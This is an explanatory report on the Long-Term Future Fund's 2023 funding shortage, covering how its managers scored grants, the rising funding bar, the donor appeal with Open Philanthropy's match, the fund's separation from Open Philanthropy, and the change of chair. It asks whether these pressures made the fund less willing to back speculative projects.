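# The Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 funding shortage and its effect on speculative grants

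## The fund and how it chose its grants

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that made small grants between 2017 and 2026 to people and projects that its managers hoped would improve humanity's long-term prospects. Most of the grants, particularly in later years, dealt with the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. Far fewer dealt with pandemics, the next most common subject. In 2023 the fund ran short of money, appealed to the public, separated from its largest donor and lost its chair. Whether the shortage also led the managers to favor safer grants over speculative ones depends partly on how they chose grants.

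EA Funds ran the LTFF alongside three other funds. "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. The fund's outlook was based on longtermism, the view that making the far future go well, for the very large number of people who may live in it, is among the most important things anyone can do now. By its closure, the LTFF had made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (EA Funds, 2026).

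### Donors and applicants

Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the largest donor in this field, had historically supplied about 40% of the LTFF's money. Linchuan Zhang, one of the fund's managers, and Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, gave that figure in *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023), which they wrote to show donors what extra money would buy. The managers sought the rest from individuals and other foundations. In 2021, for instance, they applied for $1–1.5 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another longtermist funder, according to Asya Bergal, then the LTFF's chair, in *Long-Term Future Fund: May 2021 grant recommendations* (2021).

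In a September 2023 question session on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Zhang said that the managers did not know their donors' preferences and in some cases did not know who the donors were. Zhang saw this as an advantage because nobody could pressure them. It also makes it unlikely that a shortage changed the grants through pressure from ordinary donors.

Anyone could apply. After a quick look at some 200 applications, Parikh estimated in the same session that about half of the applicants or more came through the effective altruism community and another 10–15% through training programmes in AI safety. Between March 2022 and March 2023 the fund received 878 applications and made 263 grants, averaging $34,600. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the fund's payout report for 2022 and early 2023, shows the range of grants. One person got $800 for the admission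 fee to a master's programme, another got $2,500 for a computer, and a novelist got $15,000 for a book based on the effective altruism community. At the upper end, $316,000 went to SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors.

Few other funders would consider the smaller requests. In an earlier question session, the Long-Term Future Fund's *Ask Us Anything!* (2020), the manager Oliver Habryka said that Open Philanthropy very rarely made grants below about $300,000, and that many private donors avoided giving to individuals because such gifts were not tax-deductible. Adam Gleave, another manager, said that employers are reluctant to hire people who might turn out either excellent or useless, because firing is painful, and that a stipend for six months of independent work lets such a person build a record. After Bergal became chair in 2021, the fund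 dropped its three yearly rounds and took applications all year. EA Funds' *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime* mentioned grants from $1,000 to $500,000 or more.

Other small funders existed by 2023, including Manifund and Lightspeed Grants, but Bergal, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, estimated in the 2023 session that only around 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes. For many of the others, a rejection from the LTFF may well have ended the project. In their closure notice, *Closing the LTFF* (2026), the managers singled out the ability to apply without an introduction as worth preserving.

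### How the managers decided

Each application went to one manager, whom the fund called the principal investigator. That person weighed the likely benefits, the drawbacks and the cost, and gave the application a score from -5 to +5. Other managers could then read it and add their own scores. If the average score exceeded the funding bar, the fund made the grant, subject to legal checks. The ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes the same steps at a sister fund for AI risk, and adds that almost every grant over the bar passed the checks.

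A score of zero meant that a project would have no impact. The bar was 2.0 until November 2022 and had reached 2.9 by August 2023, so the managers turned down a good deal of work that they believed would help. Zhang and Parikh explained that managers mostly tried to judge how likely an application was to reach the bar, rather than measure exactly how much good the project would do, and scored carefully only when the answer was in doubt. The difference between a 4.5 and a 3.5 may therefore be weak evidence of which project was better.

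Accounts differ on how many people scored each application. In September 2023, Zhang put the number at two or three, and the manager Daniel Eth added that more people scored larger grants and close calls. But Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), published when Bergal stepped down as chair, describes a default for most applications of one manager, with the chair also reviewing them. The accounts are consistent if Zhang's count included the chair.

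When managers disagreed, they leaned toward funding a project, as a rule of thumb, if one of them was very excited about it and the others were roughly neutral. The payout report *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) argues that one person's excitement is more likely to identify a project with very large potential than a consensus in which everyone is content but no one is very excited.

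This approach is based on hits-based giving, the practice of funding many projects that will probably fail in the expectation that a few large successes will make up for the rest. The ARM Fund compares it to venture capital and gives the example of a niche policy proposal, which governments may ignore or may adopt with enormous effect. It also notes that the comparison is limited, because an investor in a failed start-up loses only the stake, while a bad grant can do harm, for example by speeding up the development of dangerous AI. The managers therefore tried to screen out projects with a serious chance of backfiring, however large the potential benefit.

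The same payout report gives an example. Alignment Ecosystem Development, a non-profit that maintains websites and other infrastructure for people entering AI safety, received $99,330. The principal investigator strongly supported the grant, but two other managers examined it in detail and doubted that it met the bar. The managers' concerns included that the group was spread across too many projects and that weak websites might give newcomers a poor first impression of the field. The managers voted to approve the grant. The fund paid it sometime between May 2023 and March 2024, so a grant with only one strong supporter could still be approved when money was tight, although one case can't show how common this was.

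Taken literally, averaging scores against a rising bar works against projects that divide the managers. If one manager gives an application the maximum score of 5 and two colleagues give it the same lower score, it passes a bar of 2.0 when each colleague scores it just above 0.5, which is close to indifference. At a bar of 2.5, each colleague has to go above 1.25, and at 2.9, above 1.85. The enthusiast cannot make up the difference because the scale stops at 5. If all three managers instead find a project fairly good and score it equally, each score has to rise by only 0.9 as the bar goes from 2.0 to 2.9, compared with 1.35 for each of the enthusiast's colleagues.

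I would not be right to take it quite literally, because the managers could and did settle hard cases by discussion and vote.

If only two people scored an application and one gave it a 5, any score above 0.8 from the other was enough for it to clear even the 2.9 bar. In 2020 the managers had not yet decided whether it was wise to fund applications that only one of them was enthusiastic about. One manager suggested reviewing past grants whose scores had varied widely to find out.

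### Saving over months but not years

The LTFF did not build up reserves for bad years. If donations were unusually high in August, the managers might spread the money over September and October, but by default they would not hold it for the following year. Zhang and Parikh's reasons were that the managers did not consider themselves experts on when longtermist money is best spent, that a large foundation can invest idle cash more aggressively than a small fund, and that donors had complained about funds that were slow to pay out.

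Open Philanthropy, by contrast, tried to make the best grants over decades. Such a funder can draw on its capital in a poor year, whereas the LTFF had to raise its bar for grants within months or send applicants to other funders.

The policy worked in the other direction too. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) reported in its April grant decisions that an unexpected donation of about $715,000 early that year had led the managers to reopen a closed round. In February the fund had announced that its available money had more than doubled, to about $1.2 million, and that the managers could now consider much more ambitious grants and grants with longer time horizons. This is a small piece of evidence that the LTFF was more ambitious when it had more money. However, it concerns what the managers invited rather than what they funded, and by longer horizons they meant projects that would need more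 funding in later years, not projects whose benefits would arrive late.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

For most of 2022 the field expected to have plenty of money. The FTX Future Fund was a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion, according to ChainCatcher's *FTX Charity Fund FTX Future Fund team collectively resigns* (2022). The LTFF gave out roughly $10 million that year.

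FTX collapsed in November 2022. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned in an open letter that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had promised (quoted in Fortune, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, 2022). People who had counted on that money had to look for funding elsewhere. Bergal wrote that the LTFF received more applications as a result, that each decision became harder and carried higher stakes, and that the aftermath overwhelmed at least one manager.

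The managers raised the bar at the end of 2022 because the field as a whole had less money, and again in 2023 because the LTFF itself was short of cash. Other funders' money mattered because, Zhang said, the managers had tried in 2021 and 2022 to keep to a standard shared with other longtermist funders, roughly Open Philanthropy's. On that view, when another funder has to abandon good projects, the LTFF gives up more by making a weak grant, since the same money could rescue one of them. Zhang applied this in hindsight to $200,000 that the fund had given in early 2022 to the founders of Manifold Markets, a site for betting play money on forecasts, and noted that the fund would arguably have given up much more by spending that sum a year later.

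A funder can also save money by making grants smaller rather than fewer. Habryka, who had used industry pay minus 30% as a guide for stipends, wrote in the *April 2023* report that the fund should perhaps cut stipends substantially and accept the loss of some talented people, but was very unsure about this. If the managers had reduced all stipends, they could have kept more of their risky grants.

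### What "speculative" means

People call a grant speculative for at least three reasons: the work will probably fail, it will take a long time to produce any benefit, or nobody can tell beforehand whether it is any good. These often go together, especially in theoretical research, but they don't have to.

A lawyer might ask the fund for $5,000 to write a comment on a draft AI regulation. Perhaps one such comment in fifty changes anything, so the project will probably fail, but the managers can judge the draft by reading it and will know the result within a year. If the lawyer instead asked for $5,000 to archive records that regulators will need in twenty years, the project would almost certainly succeed and would be easy to assess, but the benefit would not come until then. The lawyer might also propose a new theory of legal liability, finished in three months and ready for use in court,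 in terms so unfamiliar that no manager could follow it. That project may have excellent odds, but the managers would have no way to know.

In 2021 the LTFF gave $35,000 to John Wentworth, an independent researcher, to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the idea that very different minds would arrive at the same basic concepts. The fund's *May 2021* report records that four of the six managers gave this theoretical work the maximum score. Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical research on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) was harder to assess. Habryka recommended $100,000 for it but admitted having engaged little with the central research programme and having found nobody who could explain it fairly simply. The recommendation relied on references and on the quality of Kosoy's contributions to other discussions.

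This report uses "speculative" for grants that are unlikely to succeed, or hard to judge beforehand, but would be very valuable if they worked, and "long-horizon" for grants whose benefits would come only after many years. A shortage could affect the two differently, because managers who want more certainty before they spend might turn down research they can't follow but still fund a slow project they understand well.

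The evidence has to show whether speculative or long-horizon applications' chances of being funded fell more than those of other applications as the bar rose, and whether the shortage was the reason. Finding speculative projects among those that went unfunded is not enough, because a higher bar removes grants of every kind. The pool of applicants also changed after FTX collapsed, so the mix of grants could have shifted even if the managers' preferences had stayed the same.

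## The shortage of 2023 and the appeals to donors

The LTFF's own lack of cash accounts for only the later part of the rise in its funding bar.

### Two reasons for a higher bar

After FTX collapsed in November 2022, the managers raised the bar from 2.0 to 2.5 and kept it there until July 2023. Open Philanthropy also wrote in November 2022, in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, that it would raise the bar for its own giving. *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023) reports that Bergal estimated the LTFF's new bar from the funding gaps across the whole field. Linch and calebp are the EA Forum usernames of Zhang and Parikh. EAIF is the EA Infrastructure Fund, the LTFF's sister fund for effective altruism community projects.

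Bergal and colleagues calculated that this first increase in the bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier in 2022, assuming the managers scored grants consistently over time. Open Philanthropy seems to have raised its bar even more. Michael St Jules, commenting on Zhang and Parikh's post, noted that about half of Open Philanthropy's previous longtermist grants no longer met its standard.

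The bar stood at 2.9 by August 2023. Zhang and colleagues wrote that it peaked around September and that it had gone up a few times because of the fund's own cash problems. Around the end of August, Zhang had counted only one such increase, so the managers probably raised the bar again after it reached 2.9. The managers' accounts don't include a score for the peak.

| Period | Funding bar | Six-month budget needed to fund everything above it | Main reason for the level |
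|---|---|---|---|
| Before November 2022 | 2.0 | About $7.5 million | Plenty of money in the field |
| November 2022 to July 2023 | 2.5 | About $5 million | Less money across the field |
| August 2023 | 2.9 | Between $1 million and $5 million | The LTFF's lack of cash |
| Around September 2023 | Peak, probably above 2.9 | Not stated | The LTFF's lack of cash |

The budgets in the table come from the list of example grants that Zhang and Parikh prepared for donors, and they assume applications like those of early 2023. Before November 2022, when the bar really was 2.0, the fund never spent as much as $7.5 million in six months. It received fewer good applications then. The monthly number rose from 35 in the second half of 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. Part of the 2023 shortage therefore came from growing demand, and even with a steady income the managers would have had to raise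 the bar or turn to new donors.

### One month of reserves

The LTFF had already given away more than it took in during 2022. Linch and calebp put that year's grants at $12 million and its donations at $7.4 million. The managers' lower figure of roughly $10 million for the grants still leaves a deficit. From March to May 2023 the fund spent about $1 million a month to keep the bar at 2.5. On 3 July it had $992,870 in reserves, enough for about one more month. Bergal and colleagues hoped to raise at least $10 million for the coming year.

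When a forum reader pointed out that the fund seemed to have about $2 million, Zhang replied that it had $1.8 million in the bank, but that the managers had already promised some of it to applicants.

By then, individual donors were giving only about $100,000 a month. If Open Philanthropy's 40% share refers to the 2022 total of $7.4 million, everyone else gave about $4.4 million that year, or $370,000 a month. That suggests a fall of around 70%, although some of it is seasonal because many people donate in December.

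Zhang and Parikh thought that much of the decline was due to the FTX crash, which had also left other longtermist organisations short of money. They also mentioned the poor performance of technology shares and cryptocurrency over the previous year. Neglect of fundraising may also have contributed. Parikh admitted putting little time into relations with donors, and estimated that EA Funds spent roughly 100 times as long evaluating and ranking grants as raising money.

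A user called sapphire on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss rationality and AI risk, wrote that they would be willing to send $300,000–400,000 that day if they weren't worried that AI safety was a front for funding more powerful AI. That gift would have been about half of what the fund expected from all individuals over six months.

To ration the remaining money, the managers not only raised the bar but also put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that had cleared the 2.5 bar. Bergal expected to make several of these grants once the fundraising was over. In the Long-Term Future Fund's question session in early September, Zhang said that the managers were either holding applications that fell between the old and new bars or trying to refer them to other funders, and that both slowed their replies. Zhang also mentioned a recent decision to direct almost all of the limited money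 to AI alignment research.

Not every applicant knew about the holds. One person who had applied at the end of April said they had sent two emails over four months and got no answer. They were commenting on the forum copy of the payout report, *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), where the fund replied and apologised for the delay.

These measures complicate any comparison of grants before and during the shortage. The managers may have paid a grant in the autumn that they already liked in the spring, and a project on pandemics may have gone unfunded because of its subject, regardless of how speculative it was.

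### How Zhang and Parikh arrived at the request

Zhang and Parikh published their appeal on 29 August 2023. They asked the public for about $4.4 million over six months, $2.7 million of it for the LTFF and the rest for the EA Infrastructure Fund.

They estimated that the LTFF would need $1 million a month for grants that met the 2.5 bar. Zhang added $200,000 for the fund's share of EA Funds' running costs over the six months, which brought the total the LTFF wanted to spend to $6.2 million. EA Funds had previously raised money for those costs separately, so that every dollar from the public went to grantees, and it had not yet decided for certain to stop doing so.

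Based on past donations, Parikh expected individuals to give about $700,000 without any special effort. Open Philanthropy, which was separating from EA Funds, had replaced its fixed grants with a temporary match. It would add $2 for every $1 that others donated, up to $3.5 million for each of the two funds. With the match, the $700,000 would become $2.1 million, which left a gap of $4.1 million.

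Open Philanthropy's $3.5 million in matching funds would run out once individuals had given $1.75 million. Expected donations already accounted for $700,000 of that, so Open Philanthropy would match only the next $1.05 million, adding $2.1 million. Together, these sums would reduce the gap to $950,000, which donors would have to cover without a match. The $1.05 million and the $950,000 make up the $2 million that Zhang and Parikh requested on top of the expected donations. If the match had been unlimited, donors could have closed the gap by giving about $1.37 million, a third of the total.

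Earlier in August, Parikh had announced the new arrangement with Open Philanthropy and estimated that the LTFF needed only $1.27 million in extra donations, also over six months. The two figures differ because they were calculated differently.

| Over six months | August announcement | Appeal of 29 August |
|---|---|---|
| Grants the fund wanted to make | $6.0 million | $6.0 million |
| Running costs | Left out | $0.2 million |
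| Donations expected anyway | $0.72 million | $0.7 million |
| Match needed from Open Philanthropy | About $4.0 million | $3.5 million |
| Extra donations requested | $1.27 million | About $2 million |

In the announcement, Parikh had divided the whole shortfall by three, as if every dollar would attract a match. That would have required about $4 million from Open Philanthropy, $500,000 more than it had offered. Once the match reaches its cap, donors have to cover that $500,000 and pay the $200,000 of running costs in full. These two corrections and a little rounding account for the entire difference, so the larger request doesn't mean the fund's position had worsened during August.

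The value of the match to a donor depended on how much good they thought Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money. Open Philanthropy had said that it would probably spend any unclaimed matching money on other longtermist grants. Under the appeal, Zhang gave the example of a donor who believes that a dollar spent by Open Philanthropy does 90% as much good as a dollar spent by the LTFF. Moving $2 from Open Philanthropy to the LTFF then gains only 20 cents' worth of good, so a $1 donation has the effect of $1.20. If the donor believes that Open Philanthropy's dollar does only 10% as much good, the same donation has the effect of $2.80. The LTFF receives $3 in either case. The match therefore relieved the LTFF's shortage partly with money that would probably have gone to other longtermist projects.

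### Money now or money in December

Zhang and Parikh asked donors for more money and asked for it quickly. When a reader asked how much a delay would matter, Parikh guessed that $100 immediately was about as useful to the fund as $140 in three months, or $350 in six months, when the match would be over. Zhang said that without the appeal, the fund would have got by on about $100,000 a month until November, then received perhaps $1–2 million in end-of-year donations, before matching. In that situation, Zhang would probably have preferred an extra $10,000 immediately to an extra $20,000 in December. Both managers stressed how unsure they were, and Zhang pointed out that the appeal itself would change how much a delay mattered.

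The commenter Tyler Maule found Parikh's first figure hard to believe, since it implied a return of 160% a year. Maule argued that if money was so much more valuable now, the managers could borrow against expected donations, or pay half of each stipend immediately and the rest three months later. Eth replied that delayed payments would cause many problems.

In another reply, the fund said that researchers with only three months of secure income might spend much of that time looking for jobs, and that some might leave for universities or companies. The reply also included a list of drawbacks generated by GPT-4, one of which was that short grants might favour research with quick returns over longer studies. So someone at the fund did connect tight money with shorter-term research, but as a reason to keep paying stipends up front.

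Maule's objection still has some force, because the managers expected much more money within a few months and a loan might have covered the gap. Zhang was willing to borrow against firm promises, but did not want to plan around donations that people were only considering. Zhang was also unsure whether the lull was temporary, and listed as an open question whether it made sense for the LTFF to continue at all if it couldn't raise much.

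### What the appeals raised

By 13 September the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million, counting only money already in the bank and extremely credible promises. That was more than Parikh had expected individuals to give in six months, although Zhang thought some regular donors had given earlier than usual. With the match, the total came to $3.3 million, or about $550,000 a month for the next six months.

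The fund was still about $450,000 a month below its target, but in the update Linch (2023) judged that it was no longer "very funding constrained" for that period. The money was enough for all the projects the fund would have supported with a six-month budget of $1 million, and for about half of those it would have added with $5 million.

Donations then slowed. At one point in the autumn, the LTFF had raised $1.28 million of the $1.75 million it needed to claim the whole match, and Zhang estimated a roughly 60% chance of reaching that amount. On 21 December, Zhang reported that the LTFF had reached it. Individual donations of at least $1.75 million and Open Philanthropy's contribution therefore totaled at least $5.25 million, about 85% of the $6.2 million the managers had wanted.

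The EA Infrastructure Fund, which had the same matching terms and shared the appeal, had claimed only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million by then, and Zhang expected it to miss the end-of-January deadline. Donors were evidently responding to more than a generous match.

The worst of the shortage thus lasted from about July to September 2023. The funding bar began to fall after peaking in September, well before the match was full. Any effect of the fund's own shortage on its choice of grants should be clearest in decisions made from July to September. A change that began in late 2022 would fit better with the field-wide shortage.

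The effect on total spending lasted longer. Zhang and colleagues recorded $6.29 million in recommended grants from May 2023 to March 2024, an average of about $570,000 a month. That is little more than half of the target, but the average includes both the leanest months and the recovery.

### How large was the shortage really?

The $1 million a month was the managers' estimate of the cost of funding every project above 2.5. They set both the scores and the bar, and the size of the shortage depended on the bar they chose. The fund expected $2.1 million over six months, including the match. Based on the budgets in the first table, that was $2.9 million too little for a bar of 2.5 and $5.4 million too little for the old bar of 2.0. A high enough bar would have eliminated the shortage by making the fund smaller.

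The managers also gave different figures for the same bar. In the list of example grants, Zhang and Parikh put the cost of a 2.5 bar at about $5 million over six months, which agrees with the $10 million a year in the payout report. In the appeal, they used $6 million. The difference of about $1 million is around a quarter of the $4.1 million gap.

Managers disagreed about how much money the fund could use well. Linch and calebp quoted Habryka as saying that the next $1.3 million, including the match, would pay for some of the best opportunities Habryka had seen as a grantmaker. Many participants in SERI MATS had applied for money to continue their research, and their applications were urgent and unusually good. But Habryka was unsure about the value of anything beyond roughly $2 million. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager who had just evaluated a batch of AI safety applications, wanted another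 $2–3 million and would have liked to fund between a third and a half of the batch.

Zhang and Parikh chose these quotations to persuade donors, so Habryka's doubts are probably better evidence than the enthusiasm. His doubts suggest that the case for the first $2 million or so was strong, and that the case for the full $6.2 million depended on how much one valued the projects scored between 2.5 and 2.9.

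The fund's stated need later fell. In 2023 its managers had wanted $1M a month, but a subsequent appeal, *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, put the need at "likely well over $1M annually". The later figure is a minimum, so it doesn't show that the need had shrunk to a twelfth, but it does suggest that the managers' idea of an adequate budget changed with their circumstances.

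The fund's spending power fell, however, regardless of where the managers set the bar for grants. In the spring of 2023 they gave out about $1 million a month. At the end of August, they could expect only about $350,000 a month if the appeal failed, even with Open Philanthropy's match, and would have had to cut their grants by roughly two-thirds.

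## The separation from Open Philanthropy and the change of chair

During the shortage, the LTFF also began to separate from Open Philanthropy, and Bergal, its chair since 2021, prepared to leave. These changes could have altered the fund's grants even if donations had not fallen.

### Shared staff and money

The fund's ties to Open Philanthropy went back to its first manager, Nick Beckstead, who also worked at Open Philanthropy and took on the LTFF to make grants that Open Philanthropy could not. One reason Beckstead gave for stepping down was that such grants had turned up less often than expected, according to *EA Funds* (2018), an update from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which then ran the funds.

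By 2023 the two organisations shared several people. Bergal had joined Open Philanthropy in April 2021, two months after becoming chair, Parikh wrote in EA Funds' August 2023 announcement. Max Daniel, who chaired the EA Infrastructure Fund, had joined in November 2022. Both volunteered for the funds and reported at Open Philanthropy to Claire Zabel, its senior officer for longtermist community-building grants. Zabel also sat on the board of the Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), the charity that legally housed EA Funds, and regularly met Parikh to hear about the funds and offer advice.

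Open Philanthropy also paid all of EA Funds' operating costs, about $700,000 a year. In 2022 it supplied 84% of the money donated to the EA Infrastructure Fund, about twice its share of donations to the LTFF. That February it recommended $7,783,000 for the two funds to give away over two years, according to Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support* (2022). Good Ventures is the foundation that finances most of Open Philanthropy's grants.

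Parikh stressed that this money came with few restrictions and that Open Philanthropy, as an organisation, saw little of what the funds did. Any influence it had on individual grants probably came from the managers' respect for its judgment. Several managers had told Parikh that they should give more weight to Open Philanthropy's views. Neither Parikh nor the Open Philanthropy employee who evaluated EA Funds thought this was necessary.

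In the September question session, Zhang said that, with a few exceptions, Open Philanthropy's opinion played little part in Zhang's evaluations. For example, if Open Philanthropy had already funded a project, Zhang spent less time checking whether it might damage anyone's reputation. However, Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, said in a comment on Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the managers were short of time and therefore more likely to rely on Open Philanthropy's assessment of a person or organisation.

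### Why they separated

Both organisations became more interested in making EA Funds independent after the FTX Future Fund shut down, and Open Philanthropy's staff proposed the first steps earlier in 2023. Parikh hoped that separation would bring more varied views into the field, leave small projects less dependent on one funder and make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy. EA Funds might feel less obliged to its largest donor, and could support work that Open Philanthropy found less promising. Each organisation would also suffer less from the other's mistakes. Linch and calebp added that Open Philanthropy wanted to limit the risk to its reputation.

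Zabel wrote in a section of the announcement that the temporary match replacing Open Philanthropy's fixed grants was meant to add to donations from outsiders who had judged the funds for themselves. Zabel cautioned that the match should not "necessarily be interpreted as a strong endorsement of the Funds", particularly in the future, but said that the funds seemed to have reasonable processes and had often supported valuable projects that Open Philanthropy hadn't come across. Open Philanthropy wanted to guard against its own blind spots while saving its money for the projects it thought best.

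In a comment on the August appeal, Parikh wrote that Open Philanthropy's past grants and its offer of a match were some evidence that it considered the funds a better use of the money than its alternatives. Michael St Jules replied that the LTFF might no longer meet Open Philanthropy's higher standard for longtermist grants, in which case the match would resemble the large final grant Open Philanthropy made when it left criminal justice reform. Zabel's wording is compatible with either view, and Open Philanthropy could have wanted both to make the LTFF more independent and to spend less on it.

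Parikh expected that EA Funds would have to spend much more time raising money, would probably have to reject promising applications, and would struggle to replace the two chairs. Few people had grantmaking experience, and those who might be good at it usually had other valuable work. Some also worried that a close association with effective altruism would limit their careers.

The separation was only partial. EA Funds was unlikely to let anyone chair a fund while working at Open Philanthropy, but Eth pointed out that the plan did not stop ordinary fund managers from working there. Open Philanthropy recommended another $5,026,513 to EA Funds sometime after May 2023, for regranting and operating costs. By 21 December, the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund had together claimed $4.8 million in matching money, which probably made up much of that sum. In January 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended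 a further $602,000, mainly for the salaries of operations staff, according to Good Ventures' *EA Funds — Operating Expenses (2025)* (2025). *EA Funds and CEA are merging* confirms that Open Philanthropy was still paying toward these costs when EA Funds rejoined the Centre for Effective Altruism later that year.

### The new team

Several managers joined or left during Bergal's time at the fund. Matt Wage, the previous chair, left in early 2021, and Helen Toner also left. Adam Gleave, Evan Hubinger and Kagan joined as permanent managers and then left, generally to concentrate on other work. By August 2023 the only permanent managers were Bergal, Parikh, Habryka and Zhang. The rest of the team were five guest managers, who served for limited periods alongside their main jobs.

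| Guest manager | Main work in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Daniel Eth | Independent research, mostly on AI governance |
| Lauro Langosco | Doctoral research at Cambridge on AI safety, especially demonstrations of alignment failures |
| Lawrence Chan | Safety standards for AI companies at ARC Evals, a research group |
| Thomas Larsen | Research and advocacy at the Center for AI Policy, after alignment research for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
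| Clara Collier | Editing *Asterisk*, a quarterly journal |

Langosco, Chan and Collier had joined in the previous few months. The fund wanted Langosco and Chan mainly for technical alignment grants, and Collier for communications and longtermism more broadly. Nobody on the team was a technical expert in biosecurity.

Bergal planned to step down in October. That month the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) was advertising for its first full-time chair, at a salary of $120,000–240,000. It planned to offer interviews and paid trial tasks to about 30 candidates, and the person it chose would start with a three-month trial. The managers had finished assessing the first batch of applications by 21 November, but they do not seem to have appointed anyone. In their report on grants up to March 2024, Zhang and colleagues described Parikh as the interim chair and noted that the fund was no longer considering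 applications for the post. After the 2025 merger, the Centre for Effective Altruism advertised for a head of the fund.

In the meantime, Zhang had gone from being a volunteer with a main job at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, to spending about 95% of working time on EA Funds as a paid contractor by September 2023. Much of the extra time initially went to fundraising and public communication, which Zhang said took priority over quick replies to applicants while money was short. Zhang later joined EA Funds full-time.

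If Bergal left as planned, she was still chair from July to September, when the shortage was at its worst. Parikh took over as money was returning. A turn toward safer grants that began in the summer could therefore be due to the shortage or to the new guest managers, but not to the change of chair.

### Too many applications for a part-time team

In 2020, the LTFF received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. From March 2022 to March 2023, it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. The share of applications that succeeded rose from 16% to 30%.

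Bergal estimated that most managers worked between three and ten hours a week, possibly less by 2023. If five managers each worked five hours a week, they had about an hour and a half for each of the 878 applications. Habryka put the team at about 1.5 full-time employees, which would allow closer to three and a half hours. Both figures include time spent on the applications they funded.

Habryka also estimated that Open Philanthropy's longtermist community-building team had seven or eight full-time staff and made 350–450 grants a year. The LTFF made about 250 a year, so on these rough figures each of its full-time workers handled around three times as many grants as one on Open Philanthropy's team. But Open Philanthropy's grants were much larger and may have needed more work.

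Bergal accepted much of the blame for the strain. Taking applications all year had brought in good projects that other funders missed, but managers could no longer set aside a few busy weeks for each round and had to track hundreds of separate deadlines. Newer managers needed more of Bergal's help with each application, so high turnover made the chair a bottleneck. Bergal suspected managers enjoyed the work less because they no longer discussed grants much, and described a change from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

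Between January 2022 and April 2023, half of applicants received an answer within 29 days. The average for the fund's whole history was 54 days, although Bergal warned this figure was very unstable. An average so far above the median suggests that a minority of applicants waited a very long time.

### Complaints about delays

In September 2023 Ryan Carey, a commenter in the question session, called the fund's problems severe. The average wait included easy decisions, so hard ones presumably took longer. Yet the fund's website said applicants would hear within eight weeks, and typically within four. Carey had heard of applicants who sent several emails after that deadline and waited weeks more to learn the status of their applications. Carey argued that if the LTFF could not handle basic tasks, people who wanted an alternative to Open Philanthropy should perhaps look elsewhere.

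Zhang thought this was fair and promised to correct the website, but Parikh did not think it was fair. Open Philanthropy and other funders had received similar complaints, and the LTFF had evaluated more than 1,000 applications in 16 months with mostly part-time staff. Habryka blamed the sudden growth in applications and expected the service to recover once the field had adjusted to the loss of FTX and the fund had a new chair. Another commenter replied that the growth had lasted between eight months and two years, long enough for the managers to adapt.

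Abraham Rowe, who had raised money for many non-profits, guessed in the same session that two months was faster than 80% of foundations. EA Funds cited his comment to defend itself in its response to the *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report*. The comparison is a little generous to the LTFF because a foundation's typical applicant is a charity with other income, whereas many people asked the LTFF for their living expenses.

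Slow replies may have contributed to the closure of AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field. In a comment under EA Funds' announcement, one applicant wrote that their experience with the funds was a significant part of their decision to close it. They did not describe what had happened, so it is hard to tell how much was due to delays.

Bergal thought the LTFF should return to fixed rounds if it failed to hire more full-time staff, especially a chair, within a few months. Linch and calebp wanted to halve the median wait to about two weeks, but it was still 28 days in October.

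### What this meant for unusual proposals

Kagan thought that lack of time had already made the fund less ambitious. Managers took longest to evaluate new organisations with large budgets and projects that aimed to do good in unfamiliar ways, so they found it easier to fund individuals. They also relied on personal networks and other people's impressions, which favoured applicants they already knew. Kagan had left well before the LTFF's cash ran low, because of work that followed the FTX collapse. A preference for familiar applicants is therefore not evidence by itself that the shortage made the fund cautious.

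Familiar applicants sometimes propose risky projects. Kosoy's research, for example, was speculative, and Habryka recommended it partly because of references. A busy manager may fund a strange idea from someone with a good reputation but reject the same idea from a stranger.

Kagan's solution was to hire managers with more time, even if they had less expertise. Bergal and Parikh were wary of this. In Bergal's experience, weaker evaluators sometimes rejected excellent proposals or overlooked a serious drawback, and Bergal could not tell from their summaries when this had happened. Parikh added that one manager sometimes considered a grant marginal when another, often more experienced, considered it harmful. If they were right, inexperienced managers with plenty of time could also reject good unusual proposals or approve bad ones.

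The shortage may also have led managers to think harder about some applications. Eth said that a higher bar raised the stakes of borderline decisions, because managers were now choosing between better projects, and that they seemed to deliberate more over each decision. That would help a proposal whose merits took time to see, if it reached the point of a borderline decision.

The decline in discussion could help or hurt speculative proposals. Suppose a fund has five managers besides the chair, and only one would see promise in an odd proposal. If the chair assigns applications at random, that manager gets the proposal one time in five. If all five discuss it, that manager can always argue for it, and the LTFF tended to back a manager who was strongly excited. But a manager who works alone has fewer colleagues to persuade. In practice the chair could send an application to whoever knew its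 subject best, which should improve the odds. The chair also reviewed most decisions, so the chair's own taste mattered a great deal. Parikh's taste extended to some unconventional work, as Parikh had argued that the field was spending too little on research into AI consciousness.

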